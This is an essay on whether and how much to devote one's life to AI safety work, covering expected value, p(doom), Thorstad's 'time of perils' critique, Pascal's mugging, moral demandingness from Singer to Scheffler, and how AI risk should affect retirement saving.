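Investors diversify because they dislike losing money. An altruist who maximises expected value doesn't have this reason to split their work between causes, because a loss matters to them only if it means less good gets done. They would split their work only if returns diminished, and one person contributes too little to make returns diminish noticeably. In the worked example, the 10,002nd worker achieves about 99.99% as much as the 10,001st. If AI safety was the best use of someone's first year, it will still be the best use of their second, unless they learn something new or the world changes.

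A large foundation, unlike a single graduate, can grow the field enough to reduce the value of each additional worker. Paying for it to grow from 1,000 to 10,000 workers would cut the value of the next one to a tenth, and another cause may become a better use of the money long before then. By the same reasoning, a foundation should support several causes, while a graduate should choose one, even if it is only slightly better than the next.

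Someone who doesn't yet know what they are good at, however, can find out by trying several kinds of work. The argument also applies only to the effort a person gives to doing good, and doesn't determine how much of their life that should be.

### Why p(doom) is the wrong number

The worked example does not use p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe. Lowering that probability by two percentage points saves the same number of present lives in expectation whether it falls from 50% to 48% or from 5% to 3%. One contributor to the discussion of *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* likewise separates the question of how high the risk is from the question of how far effort could reduce it.

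P(doom) and the gain from extra effort may still be connected. Suppose the chance of survival, S, follows an S-shaped curve as effort increases, staying near zero at first, rising steeply in the middle and levelling off near one. The usual formula is S = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is effort, and its slope is S(1 − S). Since p(doom), or p, is 1 − S, the gain from a little more effort is proportional to p(1 − p).

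That product, p(1 − p), is 0.25 when doom is 50% likely and about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99% likely, so the same effort achieves about 25 times less at either extreme. At Yampolskiy's 99.99%, it is 0.0001. Between 10% and 90%, however, it stays between 0.09 and 0.25. If one person puts p(doom) at 20% and another puts it at 60%, the same work is only 50% more valuable by the second estimate.

*Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains that the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), "stretches out" probabilities near zero and one. On the S-shaped curve relating effort to the probability of survival, each unit of effort multiplies the odds of survival by the same amount. Suppose a large research programme doubles them. If survival was 50% likely, it becomes 67% likely, a gain of 17 points, but if it was 1% likely, it becomes only about 2% likely. Someone who is nearly certain of doom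 might prefer to measure progress in log-odds because it looks less hopeless, but the expected number of people who live depends on the probability.

Hazem's method matches the S-shaped curve when the risk is low but differs from it when the risk is high. Because Hazem assumes that research removes a fixed fraction of the risk, raising p(doom) from 25% to 99% makes a career four times as valuable. On the S-shaped curve, the same increase makes the career about one-nineteenth as valuable. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and both may be wrong. If safety depends on one breakthrough, for example, effort could achieve nothing until that breakthrough comes.

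Uncertainty about p(doom) also affects what a pessimist should work on. Someone might think there is an 80% chance that p(doom) is 99% and a 20% chance that it is 50%. On the S-shaped curve, about 86% of the good they can expect to do comes from the 50% case, so they should mostly choose work that would help if things are less bad than they fear.

### If the future stays dangerous

The stakes are as vast as Bostrom claims only if humanity survives for a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* that people who think existential risk is high can't easily assume that it will.

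Let v be the value of a century of human life, and let r be the chance that humanity dies out in any given century, the same for every century. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the centuries gives the expected value of the future:

v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

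If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries, the chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for later ones, or v/r in total. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r. A higher r means there is more risk to remove but also a shorter expected future to save, and these effects cancel. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of value whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and even removing it entirely is worth only one century.

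Removing one percentage point of risk is worth less the higher the risk is, which weakens the argument further for a pessimist. It is worth 0.01v/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century. That is half a century if the risk is 2%, but a twentieth of a century if it is 20%. Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions. If the Nth century is worth N times as much as the present one, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is still worth only half a century. If it is worth N² times as much, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. With no growth in value, lowering the 20% risk by a tenth in every century from now on is worth about 0.56 of a century.

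The usual reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils". Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* describes this as the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the dangerous period. Thorstad agrees that this could restore the astronomical stake if the period is short and the later risk is tiny. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. (Thorstad's text gives 160, but his formula and table give 16.) With a later risk of 0.01%, it is worth 160. If the danger lasts for twenty centuries and then falls to 0.1%, the cut is worth only 0.4 of a century, because humanity would probably not reach the safe period anyway.

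Thorstad compares this with a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, they should try hard to survive it. If it lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

Thorstad then looks for reasons to expect lasting safety and finds them weak. Humanity may become wiser, but nobody has explained how that would reduce the risk a hundredfold or more. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety, but the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who fear AI blame technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, though probably not from a hostile superintelligence that had taken control of Earth.

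In a footnote, however, Thorstad sets aside the most important possibility here, that a trustworthy AI might itself end the perils, for instance by managing every other danger on humanity's behalf. Many who work on AI safety hope for something like this, and Thorstad gives no argument against it. But they have to assume a lot. The AI would have to keep preventing engineered pandemics, major wars and the building of hostile rivals for a very long time, since a risk of 0.01% a century means an average survival time of about a million years.

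*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that, given how uncertain we are, it would be overconfident to put the chance of humanity surviving for a billion years either very high or very low. This reply is powerful for someone who maximises expected value. Suppose they see only a 10% chance that the high risk will last one century and then fall to 0.01% per century. In that case, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 200 centuries, so it is worth at least 20 in expectation, whatever happens in the other 90% of cases. Thorstad's result therefore depends on near-certainty that the danger will continue, which is hard to justify.

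Thorstad's argument also doesn't undermine the worked example, because the 7,000 lives are those of people who exist now. He allows that benefits to living people may be enough to justify some work on existential risk. He disputes the claim that such work is astronomically better than everything else.

### When the chance of making a difference is tiny

The reply to Thorstad gives a lot of weight to a scenario that may be unlikely, which raises the question of how unlikely a scenario must be before a sensible person ignores it. Philosophers call a way of deciding fanatical if it lets a tiny probability of a vast good outweigh any ordinary good. Their stock example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However little you believe the stranger, a large enough promised reward would make handing over your wallet the choice with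 the higher expected value.

Work on AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if doom is likely, though its defenders often say otherwise. Thornley (2026) shows this with an example in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands on heads and to hell if it lands on tails. A stranger offers to make it land on heads in exchange for your wallet. Hell is 50% likely, but you still shouldn't hand over your wallet, because the stranger almost certainly has no influence on the coin.

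Thornley thinks that a person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough to act on, because anyone is at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak evidence, since most people have had connections this close and have never changed any of these leaders' other decisions.

In the worked example the chance is 9 in 10 million. People act on smaller chances when they vote, and hardly anyone would call them fanatics for it. A voter with a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election does $30,000 of expected good if the better result is worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people.

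Critics of the comparison with voting say that a vote does some good even when it doesn't decide the result, because it helps maintain democracy and changes the margin, which politicians watch. Voters also usually know which candidate they prefer, whereas AI safety workers disagree about which projects make catastrophe more likely. And because voting takes only an hour, a person can reasonably do it despite very long odds and still want better evidence before committing forty years to AI safety.

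*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* uses aviation as an example. Engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, yet pilots rehearse for emergencies that most of them will never face. People admire this and don't consider it a case of Pascal's mugging. But investigators can count crashes across millions of flights a year, and AI safety workers have no such record to check their methods against.

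A commenter on the LessWrong version of Thornley's post suggests a better test: whether many small actions of the same kind would add up to a significant change. In the worked example they do, because 9,000 people together lower the risk by two percentage points. Each person's chance of making the difference is small only because so many share the work, as with voters. But if a million people handed the mugger their wallets, they would almost certainly get nothing. So AI safety resembles voting rather than the mugging only if the field as a whole can lower the risk, and a high p(doom) doesn't show that it can.

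Someone who thinks one person's work can meaningfully reduce the risk doesn't need to count 10^23 future people to find a career in the field worthwhile. But if the discounts make working on AI risk look only about as good as donating, a defender of the argument might count those people again to break the tie. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^23 lives is worth 100 billion expected lives. No result from malaria research could outweigh that, and neither could evidence that the person is bad at the job, unless it showed that they do more harm than good. The argument is then of little use for choosing between jobs, because such evidence can't change its conclusion.

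### Dividing effort between moral outlooks

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, has argued for worldview diversification, or dividing resources among several moral outlooks instead of giving everything to the one that looks best. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* (2025) quotes his example of ten worldviews, in which one is five times as good as each of the others. Because returns diminish, spreading resources across all ten can do more good than putting everything into the best.

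If returns are logarithmic, the ideal split gives each worldview resources in proportion to its value. The best would get 5/14 (about 36%), and each of the others about 7%. At that point an extra person would do equal good working on any of them, and should choose the one where their own abilities are most useful. A community can therefore diversify even if each member works on only one.

A 2022 argument against this approach for longtermists is that almost no future is "AI neutral". On this view, the returns to work on AI are so high that they would stay well above those of the next-best cause even after a great many people had joined. This may have been true when the field was very small, but the claim needs rechecking as the field grows.

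*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* comes from someone who, after two years in the field, was no longer sure that it did good. Preventing extinction might let humanity spread factory farming to other planets, and Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI may have increased the risk of extinction. The post suggests that a person can hedge by donating to several causes or working on how to choose between them, or can specialise and leave the diversifying to others. A commenter objected that hedging only makes sense if AI safety is at least slightly good in expectation, because someone with no idea whether it is good or bad has no more reason to give it a tenth of their effort than all of it. The author admitted to switching between the two positions, and said that real cluelessness would push them toward causes with quicker and more predictable results.

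### Karnofsky's warning about maximising

Karnofsky has a broader worry about arguments for doing as much good as possible. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), he writes that maximising anything means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are very sure you have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists try to maximise "good", but they can't define or measure it. They disagree, for instance, about whether a larger future population would be better or worse.

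Karnofsky expects someone who derived every action from such a goal to be at high risk of becoming a bad friend and a narrow thinker. In the worked example, helping a friend move house has no value, but lying to recruit another researcher does. He doubts that any formula can capture all the habits that make people decent. He also thinks that if 80% of utilitarians in the movement concluded that their theory supports honesty and 20% concluded that it doesn't, the community would be unusually dishonest.

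A maximiser can answer that honesty and friendship make people more effective, so anyone who calculates correctly will keep them. Karnofsky mostly agrees that dishonesty would harm the goal, but he points out that spreading the goal can harm it too, because many who adopt it will calculate badly. He thought effective altruists had mostly avoided these dangers because they were moderate people who behaved much as they would have anyway. He was nervous about circles where members seemed to "show off" how extreme they were willing to be.

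One commenter thought, contrary to Karnofsky, that most people are more likely to drift away from doing a lot of good than to become fanatics. They want others to like them, have absorbed ordinary morality since childhood and want a normal life. That is probably true of most people who hear the case for working on AI risk, but it is less reassuring about the few who take the case most literally. Karnofsky worried that even a few fanatics could be enough to do harm.

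Two months after Karnofsky published the warning, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors and had misused customers' money. Karnofsky later said he was more concerned about the dangers he had described, and would rewrite the part about how the movement avoids them to be less reassuring.

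## Whether so large a danger can demand a whole life

Karnofsky worried that people who try to do the most good will often calculate badly. But suppose someone has correctly concluded that AI risk is the best cause and that another hour of their work would lower it. May they still spend that hour with a friend or their children, or reading a novel? Moral philosophers have argued about this for half a century, though usually with famine as the example.

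### From money to time

The philosopher Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) while refugees from East Bengal were dying for lack of food, shelter and medical care. He argues that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of "comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. Someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than a life. Singer thinks it makes no difference whether the person in need is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, or whether other people could also help.

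Singer argues that even if £5 from everyone would give the refugees enough, £5 is all that each person owes only if everyone actually gives. Likewise, people aren't excused from working on AI safety just because the field would have plenty of workers if every able person did their share.

Singer writes mostly about money but accepts that his argument also covers time. Given the state of the world, he says, we ought to be "working full time to relieve great suffering". He grants that people who exhaust themselves become less effective, but thinks the conclusion holds even after accounting for this. If his argument were applied to AI risk instead of famine, a weekend with friends would be permissible only if it mattered about as much as the harm that a weekend's work could prevent.

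A weaker version of the principle requires people to give up only things that have no moral significance. They would have to give up new clothes, but could keep friendships and time with their children. Singer offers this version to show that even a modest principle would change our lives. He believes the stronger version, which requires people to give until giving more would harm them as much as it helped others. Single-minded focus requires the stronger version. In a postscript, Singer denies that people may give their own interests extra weight just because those interests are theirs.

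The principle applies to harms a person can prevent, and nobody doubted that food would help the refugees. A single AI safety worker can only make a catastrophe slightly less likely. Whether a weekend off is "comparable" in importance to that reduction in risk depends on the same guess about one person's effect that made the expected-value argument so uncertain.

### Why a good person might not want to be a saint

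In *Moral Saints* (1982), Susan Wolf asks what it would be like to be as morally good as possible, and says she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are like that. Someone who spends all their time feeding the hungry has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve their backhand. Nobody needs any particular one of these, but Wolf thinks a life without anything like them would be "strangely barren".

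She is more troubled by how a saint gives things up. A swimmer who sacrifices everything for the Olympics wants one thing more than the others. A saint's wish to be as good as possible overrides other desires rather than just outweighing them, so the sacrifice feels like an order. If a saint gives up a fishing trip easily, Wolf doubts that they ever loved fishing. If giving it up hurts, she suspects that they are driven by self-hatred or a fear of damnation.

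Some AI safety researchers are more like the swimmer. They find the problem fascinating and would rather work on it on a Saturday than do anything else. Wolf's criticism applies to people who would rather be doing something else but feel they aren't allowed to, so it hardly applies to these researchers.

Wolf argues that it isn't always better to be morally better. She doesn't say that the saint has made a moral mistake, and she thinks Mother Teresa was obviously morally better than Katharine Hepburn, but she finds it equally reasonable to take either as a role model. In her view, a person who loves the oboe has a good reason to play it and does not have to "apply for permission" on moral grounds first.

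In *Saints*, Adams (1984) replies that real saints are neither bland nor joyless, and that many people have found them too truthful to be nice. This is a fair objection to Wolf's portrait, but being joyful would not give a saint more time for pursuits such as playing the oboe. A more serious gap in Wolf's view is that someone could agree with all of *Moral Saints* and still not know whether to take Saturdays off while billions of lives are in danger. Wolf admits that the happiness a person gains from a rounded life is "pathetically small" beside the good they could do by devoting themselves to people in need, and she doubts that any theory can tell us how moral to be.

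### Projects that make a life one's own

Bernard Williams makes a different objection in *Utilitarianism* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Williams's example, which also appears in the abridged *Against Utilitarianism*, is George, a chemist in poor health with small children and no job. A colleague can get him work in a chemical weapons laboratory. George opposes such weapons, but a utilitarian would tell him to accept, because a more zealous chemist will take the post if he refuses.

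Williams thinks that is wrong because people build their lives around what he calls commitments, for instance to a person, a cause or a career. To expect George to drop his commitment whenever other people's plans change the utilitarian total is to treat him as a mere "channel" between everyone's projects and the best outcome, which Williams calls an attack on his integrity "in the most literal sense". The objection doesn't depend on George feeling bad, since a utilitarian can count his feelings along with everyone else's.

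The same could happen to a violinist who learns that AI companies have started moving faster. Strangers' actions have changed the total, and on a strict utilitarian view the violinist may now have to give up what their life was about.

But a cause can be a commitment too, so the argument from integrity applies as much to a researcher who has built a life around AI safety as to the violinist. It has little force for a 19-year-old who hasn't yet built a life around anything. Williams also doesn't think integrity always takes priority. In his other example, a captain will have twenty captives shot unless a visitor, Jim, shoots one of them, and Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it. If nineteen lives can outweigh Jim's horror of killing, a person who could save thousands in expectation can't rely on integrity alone. But Williams leaves open how much it matters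 that the captives are real people in front of Jim rather than hypothetical or future ones.

### A permission to favour oneself

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Samuel Scheffler (1994) tries to develop a moral theory that limits what morality can demand of a person. Consequentialists hold that people must always bring about the best available outcome. Scheffler thinks people are always permitted to do this, but not always required to. He gives each person an "agent-centred prerogative", a permission to give their own interests more weight than an impartial observer would.

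Suppose a person may count their own losses M times as heavily as other people's. They may then choose a less good option as long as the good they forgo is no greater than M times what they would lose by choosing the better one. In the earlier worked example, an AI safety career saved 6,625 more lives in expectation than a generous donor did. If the safety career would be as bad for a person as losing half their life, they may donate instead only if M is at least 13,250. After the discounts, the safety career saved only three more lives in expectation, so an M of 6 is enough.

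A fixed multiplier M therefore fails to protect a person's own interests when the stakes are high enough, and if Bostrom's 10^23 future people count, no plausible M would be large enough. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* keeps the prerogative but drops the proportional link between the size of a loss and the strength of a reason, which might avoid this problem.

Shelly Kagan's *Does consequentialism demand too much?* defends strong moral demands by rejecting three attempts to show that people may sometimes pursue their own projects at the expense of the overall good. David Heyd argues that nobody can weigh reasons for helping others against reasons for pursuing one's own ends. Kagan replies that it is then hard to see why a person must ruin their shoes to save a drowning child. Thomas Nagel argues that a desire someone has adopted, such as the desire to climb a mountain, gives a reason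 only to that person. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the climber's reason can outweigh the child's need. Samuel Scheffler appeals to the natural independence of each person's point of view to justify letting people give their own interests extra weight. But if I may count my interests more than yours, I could apparently harm you for a smaller gain of my own, unless the theory separately forbids it.

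Kagan's challenge is uncomfortable because most people feel sure they may spend an evening with their family but can't say why. The challenge isn't conclusive, since people can be right about something before anyone has explained it. In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, Scheffler describes ordinary morality as caught in a "normative squeeze" between those who think one should always pursue one's own good and those who think one should promote the good of all. Anyone who insists on favouring themselves a little therefore has to explain both why they may do it at all and why they shouldn't do it completely.

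### Fires and wars

People who accept some or all of this may reply that it applies only in normal times. Nobody practises music in a burning house, and in wartime people put up with conscription and years away from their families. If AI may soon kill everyone, perhaps we are in a similar emergency now.

A fire usually lasts a few hours, and the people who fight it can make up for missed dinner and sleep the next day. A parent who puts off time with a small child for twenty years can't make up for it, because the child has grown up. Armies at war give soldiers leave and eventually send them home, but a volunteer in AI safety has no commander to grant leave and no agreed end to wait for. If timelines lengthen, the volunteer may have to start the final three-year push again.

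Singer would not accept duration as an excuse. He describes Bengal as the latest in a series of emergencies, and his principle would require someone who passed a drowning child every morning to wade in each time. He may be right, but then calling AI risk an emergency does not strengthen its claim on us. If emergencies justify extreme demands because they are short, decades of AI risk don't qualify. If length makes no difference, people already owed the same effort to fighting famine and malaria, and those who never felt bound to give everything to either should ask why they feel bound to give everything to AI risk.

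One person's help is also much less decisive than at the pond, where wading in saves the child. In the worked example, a whole career has less than a one-in-a-million chance of averting the catastrophe. Some people may think they owe more to a child they can certainly save than to a remote chance of saving billions. The comparison with war is inconclusive. We expect soldiers to risk everything even though a single soldier is rarely decisive, but a government decides how many soldiers it needs and shares out the burden by law.

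Singer considers the objection that if everyone gave as much as they could to the refugees, there would be more than the refugees could use, and some of the sacrifice would be pointless. He replies that people who give later will know how much is still needed. A relief fund can publish a target, but nobody knows how many hours of work would make AI safe, so volunteers have no total at which they can stop.

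The comparison with a fire does fit some situations. An engineer who discovers a week before a release that a model is dangerous should cancel their holiday. The task is urgent, it has an end, and perhaps nobody else can do it.

### Rest as a way of working better

Many people defend private life on the grounds that rested people do more good. Smart similarly suggested that taking a break from good works may lead to more of them. This is probably often true, but it justifies only as much private life as helps a person do more good.

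Suppose, as an invented example, that someone who works h hours a week produces h × (1 − h/120) units of useful research. Output peaks at 30 units in a 60-hour week. A person who works 90 hours produces only 22.5 units and should rest more. But a person who works 40 hours and spends the evenings with their family produces 26.7 units, about 11% below the peak. If rest is justified only by the research it makes possible, this person ought to work another 20 hours a week.

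Short timelines make this defence even weaker. A night's sleep helps with tomorrow's work, but a long holiday or a new friendship may take months or years to improve it. Someone who expects the outcome of AI to be decided within a year has little professional reason to avoid burning out in two. If anything, they have more reason to see their friends, because there may not be many more chances. Bloom's advice to have some good things now, in case the future never comes, holds up better on a short timeline than advice based on productivity.

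Wolf noticed that this defence allows a utilitarian only a carefully monitored amount of music or gardening, and only if they are willing to stop whenever it no longer serves the general good. She thinks only weak and rather peculiar passions could survive under those conditions. A father who reads to his daughter because it restores his concentration has, in a phrase Wolf takes from Williams, "one thought too many". Some people who work on AI risk say that having to justify their rest is itself a burden.

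A fixed rule, such as never working on Sundays, doesn't free a strict utilitarian from having to keep checking, for a reason Williams explains. A rule of thumb saves the effort of examining every case, much as a company may find it cheaper to accept a small billing loss than to interrupt its process. But once someone notices that working this Sunday would do more good, they have already made that effort and have no reason left to follow the rule. A conscientious person will keep noticing such cases, while someone who believes that Sunday is theirs to spend doesn't need to look for them.

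### Darts or treaties

In 1948, three years after Hiroshima, many people wondered how to live with the atomic bomb. C. S. Lewis (1948), in *On Living in an Atomic Age*, told them to live as people had lived with plague and Viking raids. He pointed out that they were all going to die already and that the bomb had added one more way to die. If it came, they should be working, reading, bathing the children or playing darts with friends, not "huddled together like frightened sheep". Muehlenberg (2022), in *Living During the End of All Things*, notes that in an earlier talk Lewis had also advised people to carry on.

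Lewis anticipates the objection that the bomb might end civilisation as well as individual lives. He answers that the suns will eventually run down and all life will end anyway. In his analogy, passengers who know their ship is sinking will care if the boiler might explode, but they will be less desperate than those who expected to reach port. This is the weakest part of the essay, because a person who is sure to die by ninety still has reason to avoid dying at thirty. As one reader replied online, it matters a good deal if humanity ends thousands or millions of times sooner than it otherwise would.

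Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draws the opposite lesson. Gioino reported that Soares said of Lewis's bomb, "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties."

If someone has a darts match on the same evening as a public meeting about AI treaties, Soares's remark is a reason to go to the meeting. Lewis objects to letting fear of the bomb dominate one's mind. He isn't recommending darts as an alternative to politics, and he includes work among the sensible things to do. Lewis is mainly concerned with how to live under a danger, and Soares with what to do about it. The same person could lobby on Tuesday and play darts on Wednesday, and Soares's remark doesn't show that they must lobby on both days.

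Lewis insists that people should never put survival first, even the survival of the species, and that survival is worth having only if it comes by "honourable and merciful means". This principle restricts how people may fight a danger more than how many hours they may spend on it, so it would rule out lying to recruit a researcher but not working late.

Soares is also closer to Lewis than his remark suggests. According to Lawson's 2025 review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Yudkowsky, ends by quoting Lewis's line about "sensible and human things". In Raskin's *Interview with Nate Soares*, Soares said he expects to die from AI. He also said that he thinks about work on long walks and does mathematics purely for fun, though he had done little mathematics while writing the book.

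### A parent with a job offer

Suppose an AI safety organisation in another city offers a job to a skilled engineer with two children at primary school. If the family moves, the engineer's partner will have to leave a job, the children will lose their friends, and a grandmother who lives nearby will see them only a few times a year.

Singer's stronger principle requires the engineer to compare these losses with the harm the job would prevent, counting everyone equally. The upheaval is a real loss but hardly as bad as a death, so the family should go if the move would save even a few lives in expectation. The weaker principle would let them stay if what they would lose is morally significant. Someone persuaded by Kagan would ask the engineer for a reason to stay beyond its being their own family. Scheffler would let the engineer go, but would also let them stay if the job's advantage were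 small enough relative to the personal cost. However, his permission covers only the engineer's own sacrifices and doesn't settle what a parent owes to children who didn't volunteer to make any.

Wolf would say that loving one's life in a town is a good reason to stay there and needs no apology, even if leaving would be morally better. Williams would want to know what the engineer's life is about. George had convictions against taking a job whose pay his family needed, whereas the engineer may believe in the job but have family reasons to refuse it. If the engineer has worried about AI for years and cares little for their present work, refusing might betray who they are more than accepting would.

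Someone who values rest only because it improves work would treat the children's unhappiness mainly as a possible distraction, at least when deciding how hard to work. Lewis would want the engineer to bathe the children whichever city they live in. Soares would presumably want the engineer to do something about the danger, though not necessarily by taking a new job. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon was about to resign in September 2026, Soares suggested he consider organising his colleagues instead, and was later glad that Coxon ignored the suggestion.

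Before deciding, the engineer could ask the employer how good the next candidate is. If that candidate would do the job almost as well, moving would prevent very little harm, so even under Singer's stronger principle the family could probably stay.

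## Saving, studying and having children when the world may end

Suppose a person has no realistic way to affect the risk from AI but thinks it may cut their life short. If they want their own life to go well, they still have to decide how much to give up now for a future they may not have.

### The chance of growing old

To plan with a p(doom), a person first has to turn it into a chance of being alive in a particular year. Take even odds of catastrophe within ten years, which is slightly more hopeful than the view that Gioino reported from Nate Soares, who has stopped paying into his retirement account. If the hazard rate is the same every year, the yearly chance of survival is the tenth root of 0.5, or about 0.933, so the hazard rate is about 6.7%. The chance of survival is then 50% at year 10, 25% at year 20 and 12.5% at year 30. Someone who puts the risk at 10% per century faces about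 0.1% a year and has a 97% chance of reaching year 30. (These figures leave out ordinary causes of death.)

The two views' figures are very far apart at year 30, when a 35-year-old saving to retire at 65 would need the money. For a student deciding whether to finish a degree next summer, the relevant figures are those for year 1, which are 93% and 99.9%.

The assumption that the risk stays constant from year to year is doubtful, because people who expect a catastrophe soon often expect the danger to peak when AI overtakes human abilities. If the danger ends after ten years, a person with a 50% chance of surviving that decade also has a 50% chance of reaching year 30, compared with 12.5% if the risk stayed constant.

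Doubt about which forecasters to believe has a similar effect. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a pessimist who puts the risk of catastrophe at 90% per decade and an optimist who puts it at 10%. The chance of catastrophe in the first decade is still 50%. But the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 30 years is 36.5%, the average of 0.1³ and 0.9³, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the optimist is right.

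### How much to save

A simple model shows what these numbers could mean for retirement. A person earns all their income in one period and lives on their savings in a second, thirty years later. They earn no interest, have no other pension and leave nothing to heirs. Their wellbeing in each period is the logarithm of what they spend, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount. If they save a share s of their income and reach the second period with probability p, they should choose s to maximise

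ln(1 − s) + p ln(s).

Saving slightly more lowers utility in the first period at a rate of 1/(1 − s) and raises expected utility in the second at a rate of p/s. Setting these rates equal gives s = p/(1 + p).

| Belief about the risk | Chance of reaching year 30 | Share of income saved |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | 100% | 50% |
| 10% per century | 97% | 49% |
| Even odds in ten years, then safety | 50% | 33% |
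| Even odds in ten years, from averaging the pessimist and the optimist | 36.5% | 27% |
| Even odds in ten years, at a constant rate | 12.5% | 11% |

The last three people would all report the same p(doom) for the next ten years, but one of them should save three times as much as another.

The person with no risk saves half their income only because the model makes retirement as long as working life. If retirement is half as long, that person saves 33%, and the one facing constant even odds saves 6%. Leaving out interest doesn't change these results, because with logarithmic utility a higher return makes saving more rewarding but also means that less saving is enough, and the two effects cancel.

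A pension greatly affects how much a person should save. If it is worth an eighth of their earlier income, someone with a 12.5% chance of collecting it should save nothing more, while someone certain to collect it should still save 44% of their income.

A stronger dislike of poverty is a reason to save more. In the basic model, an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person who spends twice as much. If it is worth only an eighth as much, the person with a 12.5% chance of reaching year 30 should save a third of their income rather than 11%. They would then spend half as much in old age as before, so each dollar would be worth eight times as much to them, which offsets the one-in-eight chance of living to spend it. The right amount to save can therefore depend as much on how badly a person would mind being poor at seventy as on their view of AI.

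In November, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* One person replied that even someone who puts the chance of dying within two years at 80% should prepare to survive and live for decades more. In the model, a 20% chance of reaching retirement justifies saving 17% of income, a third of the normal amount. But the person who replied assumed that the danger would pass after two years. If the risk of dying stayed at 80% every two years, the chance of living another ten years would be about 3 in 10,000, and saving for retirement would be pointless.

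### If AI changes what money is worth

AI could also make savings more or less valuable even if it causes no catastrophe. Elon Musk expects such abundance that saving for retirement will be irrelevant. Fortune (2026) reported his prediction alongside a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had emergency savings to cover three months of expenses. The other 45% have a more urgent reason to save than retirement, because they could lose their jobs next year. Even a person who faces a 6.7% annual risk of AI catastrophe should expect to need rent money then.

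In *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, Denkenberger (2025) gives a rule of thumb that treats doom and abundance alike. A person estimates the probability that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire, and saves that percentage of what they would normally save. At 50%, they would save half as much under this rule, but two-thirds as much under the two-period model if savings are useless once transformative AI has arrived. Denkenberger's own early calculations also suggested saving somewhat more than the rule implies. He makes exceptions for people whose employers match their contributions generously and for those who expect to lose their jobs to AI soon, though he suspects the latter group would benefit even more from being able to change occupation quickly than from savings.

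Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that people have less reason to save if they expect to die soon or to become so rich that extra money hardly matters. Either expectation, if widely held, should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). In the simplest version of their theory, the real rate is r = ρ + g/σ, where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption and σ is their willingness to move spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% gives a rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Extinction risk has the same effect as extra impatience, so a constant hazard rate of 6.7% a year would add about seven percentage points.

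However rich growth makes everyone, an extra dollar may stay valuable if new goods that people badly want keep appearing, perhaps including a treatment for ageing. This exception does not apply to extinction.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) reaches the opposite result by changing one assumption. In its model, AI takes over all human work, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on how rich it is, relative to others, when the technology arrives. If a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more, households try to get ahead of each other and begin by saving about 80% of output, but none gets ahead because the others are saving too. If each household instead receives an AI worker that exactly replaces its wages, households run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be rich later.

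Maresca calls the high savings rates "admittedly extreme", and the model leaves out extinction. The model also gives ordinary households less reason to save than it first seems to, because Maresca thinks control of AI may go disproportionately to the very richest. In that case, a modest household would gain almost nothing by saving a few thousand dollars more than its neighbours. The prospect of surviving a world transformed by AI is therefore no clear reason to save more or less. Saving in case of job loss is easier to justify, because the money would help in any world where people still pay for food and housing.

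### Mowshowitz's case for a normal life

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) told readers of his newsletter to live normally, save, avoid large debts other than a mortgage, and have children if they wanted them. He thought that AGI built reasonably soon would very likely destroy everything of value, but he was unsure when it would come and thought ordinary life might well continue for decades.

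He recommends saving nearly all of what one would otherwise save for retirement. He prefers to call this building up assets, because the money might be useful in a crisis long before retirement. American retirement accounts are also less restrictive than people fear. Emptying one early takes about a week and costs a 10% penalty plus the tax due, but after several years of growth the tax advantages can outweigh the penalty.

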